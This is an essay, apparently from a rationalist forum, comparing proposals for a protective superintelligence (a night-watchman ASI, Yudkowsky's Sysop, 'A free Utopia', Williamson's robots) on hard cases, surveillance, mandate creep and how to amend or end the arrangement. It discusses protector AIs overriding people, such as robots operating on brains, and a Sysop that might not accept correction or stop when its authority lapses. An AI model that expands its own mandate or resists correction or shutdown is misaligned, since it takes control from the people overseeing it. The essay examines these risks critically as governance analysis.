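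Like a court-ordered interlock, a slap-drone restricts only someone who has already offended. The killer keeps his home, his hobbies and any friends who stay. But the drone comes too late to protect the first victim. A society might accept that if murders are rare, but not if a first offence could kill a million people. The Culture doesn't rely on drones alone. Gurgeh adds that it is hard to get away with anything when everybody has a terminal, the device people use to communicate.

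In Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands* (1947), an inventor called Sledge builds robots after his discoveries have led to a terrible war. He instructs them to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. The robots spread from planet to planet and follow these instructions by forbidding people to drive, cook with sharp knives or play rough sports. When someone is miserable about this, they operate on his brain to make him happy, and they eventually do this to Sledge. People sit with folded hands because there is nothing left for them to do.

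Williamson's robots differ from the Minds mainly in what they try to prevent, since the robots aren't cruel and the Minds are at least as powerful. The drone stops one man from killing again, while the robots also guard people against accidents and sadness. Sledge wanted to end war, but his robots guard against "harm", which includes far more.

### Three hard cases

An earlier LessWrong post, *A free Utopia*, tries to define harm more carefully. It proposes four laws, which AI police would enforce. Nobody may physically harm others without their permission, damage their property without permission, restrict their freedom, or plot to have any of this done. One reader asked whether the post was satire, but it is a useful comparison because it tries to protect people with very few rules.

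The table shows how four mandates would apply to a dangerous sport, a parent's treatment of a child, and risky research. Except for the boxing result for *A free Utopia*, the answers are inferred from each system's rules.

| Protector | Boxing | A father who beats his son | A laboratory that makes a virus more contagious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night-watchman ASI | Leaves it alone | Leaves it to national courts | Monitors it, and steps in if it threatens mass death |
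| Yudkowsky's Sysop | Allows it between willing adults | Stops him | Stops it before the virus can reach anyone unwilling |
| *A free Utopia* | Allows it with permission | Stops him | Allows it until someone plots or is about to harm others |
| Williamson's robots | Forbid it | Stop him | Forbid it |

Boxing is a hard case even for a system that respects permission, because a boxer who agreed to fight may become too concussed to judge whether he should go on. If the AI police rely on his earlier permission, they may let him die. If they ask what he would want with a clear head, they have to guess at his reflective wishes, which a narrow mandate was supposed to avoid. The night watchman avoids this problem because a boxing match can't kill thousands of people, so it would leave boxers to the referee and the laws of their own country.

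Permission helps even less with children, because a child can't give it the way an adult can. Any protector that covers individual violence would stop a parent from beating a child. Suppose instead that a father withholds insulin from his diabetic daughter because he trusts in prayer. She'll die without it, though he hasn't touched her. The protector will let her die unless it counts a failure to act as harm, and then it has to supervise what every family does about food and medicine.

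Another parent might keep a son away from school and teach him that all outsiders are wicked. The boy has no injuries, but he may grow up unable to live anywhere else. The third law of *A free Utopia* forbids restricting anyone's freedom, but even setting a child's bedtime does that. Nozick raised a similar problem, about a community that didn't want its children to learn about a sexually free one a hundred miles away, and left it open. The night watchman would leave all these children to their national governments, so it wouldn't help a child in a country that tolerated beatings.

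Research is the hardest case because the danger may come long before anyone attacks. A laser is harmless until someone aims it, so a protector can wait for the last step. But a contagious virus can escape from a careful laboratory, and once a scientist has published a recipe, nobody can withdraw it, so the protector has to act on a probability. Suppose a project has one chance in ten thousand of starting a pandemic that kills ten million people, for an expected toll of a thousand deaths, and might also lead to a vaccine that saves five thousand. On those figures it should go ahead, but nobody could measure either number with much confidence. A protector told to block anything that "might yield a weapon" would block the project anyway, along with much of chemistry and rocket science.

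The night watchman would be strictest with AI research, blocking or auditing any training run that might produce a rival. Its author expects it to keep improving itself so that it can safely permit increasingly powerful systems. Most people would see these restrictions as a distant technical matter, but an AI researcher would need its permission to do her life's work.

### How much it would have to see

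The night watchman's mandate limits what it may stop, but it still has to look for threats in many places. The proposal's author wants surveillance to be minimally intrusive. Columns of tanks are easy to spot. The author thinks bioterrorism would be trickier but guesses that it is "ultimately not that hard" to detect. Keeping surveillance minimally intrusive depends heavily on that guess, since an attacker may look like any other biologist.

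The Sysop would need even more surveillance. Yudkowsky wanted it to keep an unobtrusive presence on Earth, partly to make sure that nobody created an AI capable of suffering and tormented it on a home computer. That would require monitoring what was running on every home computer.

One commenter on *A night-watchman ASI* proposed AI inspectors that would report only on weapons and whose operators would then erase everything else from their memory. A human who searches a house for a bioweapon can't forget the love letters he found there. Another commenter replied that people wouldn't trust a promise to search only for bioweapons, and that even an honest government would be tempted to use the searches for something else. Both are right, because erasing the inspectors' memory would protect people from gossip and blackmail but not from a government that changed what the inspectors looked for.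 Bostrom's freedom tags carry the same risk of expanding in scope.

Laboratories could also agree to inspect each other. This would suit biologists who want to reassure their colleagues, but a third commenter pointed out that it does little if a dangerous weapon is cheap and easy to make at home.

### Where violence begins

Readers of the essay soon found cases that a rule against violence doesn't settle. For example, the Chinese government could send police officers to Taiwan to arrest people. Or a state could begin killing an ethnic minority, which then tries to secede, and the rule doesn't settle whether the night watchman would help the minority, let other countries help, or stop the fighting. The essay lists genocide among the things to prevent, but a government can oppress people brutally for decades without committing genocide.

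The duty to prevent underhanded negotiation is vaguer still. In the essay's example, the United States tells Muslim countries to sign a deal or it will draw pictures of Muhammad. Drawing the pictures would normally be legal, but the threat makes it extortion. Governments also threaten tariffs and the withdrawal of troops, however, and one commenter objected that most negotiating tactics involve some pressure of this kind. A night watchman with this duty would have to judge which forms of pressure were fair. The commenter reasonably complained that the essay gives its night watchman duties well beyond peacekeeping.

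The problem is worse in *A free Utopia*. One reader pointed out that telling someone a fact can reduce the range of things she is likely to do. AI police might conclude that conversation restricts freedom and stop people from talking to each other.

The mandate could also grow because people sincerely wanted it to. Another commenter worried that one country might use a superintelligence to disrupt another's culture with propaganda. This could do enormous damage without any violence, so voters might reasonably ask the night watchman to stop it. The watchman would then have to distinguish propaganda from legitimate persuasion, which is close to deciding what people may say.

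Nozick imagined how far this kind of growth could go. People begin by selling shares in their rights over themselves, such as the right to decide what drugs they take. After many voluntary sales, nearly everyone owns a share in everyone else, and they hold meetings to vote on each other's lives. No individual is anyone's master, but other people together hold as much power over each person as a master would.

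The night-watchman essay suggests several ways to settle unclear cases. A court could rule on them, perhaps with AI assistance. The system could predict what a chosen panel of people would agree on, or work out a fair bargain between the world powers, weighted by their strength. It might also consist of three separate AI systems, one to decide on an action, another to check that the mandate allows it, and a third to carry it out.

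A court is the best of these options. Nobody could easily check a prediction about an imaginary panel, and a bargain in proportion to strength would favour large countries in disputes with small ones. Courts are slow, but the night watchman could stop a suspicious shipment immediately and defend the decision in court later, much as states can suspend a driving licence before a hearing. The mandate could also require the system to do nothing in unclear cases that aren't urgent. Some victims would then wait longer for help, but governments would have to expand the mandate openly instead of letting the system do it for them.

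### Leaving, amending and ending the arrangement

Under Nozick's framework, a person who hates her community's rules can move. He admits that this is easier to say to someone who hasn't joined yet than to someone who has lived there for thirty years. His remedy is for people to join under a contract that compensates them if the community later changes certain rules. They can spend the money on moving. Leaving also raises difficulties when a community has paid for a doctor's training on the understanding that she would work there, or when a man wants to leave his children behind or escape a punishment.

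The right to leave can protect people from a bad community, but not from the authority above all the communities. Nozick says he has nothing special to add about how to control an authority strong enough to do its job. Nobody could emigrate from the night watchman either. One commenter suggested several night watchmen with separate territories, so that people could move to the one they preferred. The right to leave would then offer some protection from the night watchmen too. But if each one is free to set its own limits, Yudkowsky's problem with the cards returns, because a lax one might let somebody build an aggressor that threatened everyone. The essay mentions a narrower variation, in which the Chinese night watchman oversees the United States and its allies and the American one oversees everybody else. The essay doesn't settle what would happen if the two disagreed about Taiwan.

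If people can't leave, they need a way to change the protector. Jim Fehlinger raised this with Yudkowsky on a mailing list in 2001. He wrote that a Sysop that lasted forever might go wrong and need correcting, and he wondered whether it should be programmed to stop once people had developed far enough. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: Sysop vs. Liberty*, rejected the word "programmed" because he saw the Sysop as a superintelligence that had itself chosen the job. It could presumably also choose to stop, but that would do little for people who thought its judgement had gone wrong.

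The night watchman proposal does better because its design allows for amendment and retirement. Both would need a consensus of the world's major powers. The rules wouldn't name the United States or China, because either might be unimportant in a hundred years, just as a treaty that once gave the Vatican great power would look odd if it still did so today. Someone would still have to decide which countries counted as major powers, and ordinary people would have a say only through their governments.

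Consensus also makes repeal very difficult. If seven powers have to agree and one of them benefits from how the system interprets its mandate, that country can keep it running forever. Countries couldn't use force instead, since the night watchman would prevent it. A commenter noted that a ban on war changes every later negotiation, including any over ending the arrangement, because each country's bargaining position depends on what happens if talks fail. The rule is less rigid than the God Machine's permanent lists, since the system wouldn't alter anyone's vote, but a single veto could have much the same effect.

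It would help if the night watchman's authority expired every ten years unless the powers renewed it. If renewal also needed everyone's agreement, though, a country that wanted to invade its neighbour could end the protection by refusing. Requiring a large majority, perhaps five of the seven powers, would be safer because no single country could then force the system to continue or stop. The powers would also need to reconsider the mandate's definitions at each renewal, because a system that had stretched the meaning of violence might be popular with the governments it favoured.

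None of this works unless the night watchman stops when its authority runs out, and the powers could ensure that only before they switched it on. The first review should therefore come early, while countries still have the soldiers, inspectors and diplomats they would need to keep the peace without it.
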